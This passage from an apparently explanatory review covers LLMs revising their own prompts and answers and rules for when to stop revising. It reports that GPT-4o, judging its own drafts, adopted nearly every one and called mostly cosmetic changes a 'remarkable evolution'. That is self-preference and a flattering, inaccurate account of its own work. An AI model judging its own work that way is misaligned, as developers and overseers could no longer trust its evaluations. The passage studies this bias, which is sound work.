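| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Later versions of the prompts were mostly no better than earlier ones. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first prompt they wrote, and their six later changes were evenly split between improvements, declines and no difference. Even the first prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 to 2,400 words, and its answers got worse more often than they got better. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 76 comparisons, each with a single answer per version.

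The GPT-4o result bears on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work. During the runs, GPT-4o adopted nearly every draft and described one as a "remarkable evolution" when the changes were mostly to adjectives and headings. In the blind test, it could not tell the old answers from the new. Its approval therefore probably depended on being told which version was new, which is easy to hide from a judge. However, the blind test can't remove a preference for a style that both versions share.

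Stroganov also searched 631 of the models' notes and found no mention that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. A hindsight judge that scores one continuation of each turn also fails to account for chance.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is based on the size of the edits. Wu, Xu and colleagues count a text as settled when two passes in a row each change it by less than 2 per cent and leave its length nearly the same. This rule detects settled wording and saves money, but it doesn't check whether the content is right. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an editor who turns "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent", which changes a 1,000-character abstract by only half a per cent.

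Edit size would have been a poor guide to when to stop revising some of the self-written prompts. GPT-4o replaced about 30 per cent of its prompt's distinct words at each revision without affecting its answers, so a stopping rule based on edit size would have let it continue for no benefit. GPT-5.1's answers got worse even though its consecutive prompts mostly shared at least 85 per cent of their vocabulary.

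A rule can also check for cycles. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro kept returning to earlier personas, such as the Weaver and the Gardener, every four or five versions. Checking only the version two steps back would miss a cycle that long, so a developer would have to compare each new version with all earlier ones.

A rule needs some measure of quality to detect that an answer has become worse. In *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026), GPT-4 estimated the error in each revision from three signs: whether five fresh attempts agreed, how confident the model said it was, and whether each step followed from the last. The system stopped when the estimate barely changed, and restored the previous version when the estimate rose by more than 0.1. Accuracy on the paper's reasoning tasks was 79.8 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent without restoring earlier versions. However, the system treated a rise of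 less than 0.05 as no change, so it stopped and returned the slightly worse answer.

A model's own estimate can also fail completely. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) tested models that mark an object in a picture and then adjust the mark. Neither the model's confidence nor any other available sign showed when to stop adjusting.

Revision is much safer with an outside check. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) had small models revise programs. When the models had to keep revising, nearly every pass broke more programs than it fixed. When they stopped revising each program once it ran successfully, the number of solved problems rose with every pass. The check effectively reduces *b* to zero, so even a weak reviser can't make the results worse.

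Another option is to predict from the first answer whether revision will help, and Zhang trained a filter to do this. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8 per cent without revision, 72.3 with it and 86.0 with the filter. For another model on questions about cause and effect, revision raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but the filter blocked revision, so accuracy stayed at 56.1. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports that stopping at a well-chosen threshold works better than a fixed number of passes, because each pass improves quality less than the one before but takes about as much computation.

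In dialogue, a developer could supplement the earlier check, which uses several forward models, by comparing the original turn and the rewrite blind, in both orders, and keeping the original unless the rewrite wins. Without this comparison, it is safer to rewrite each turn once and spend the remaining computing time on independent alternatives to it.
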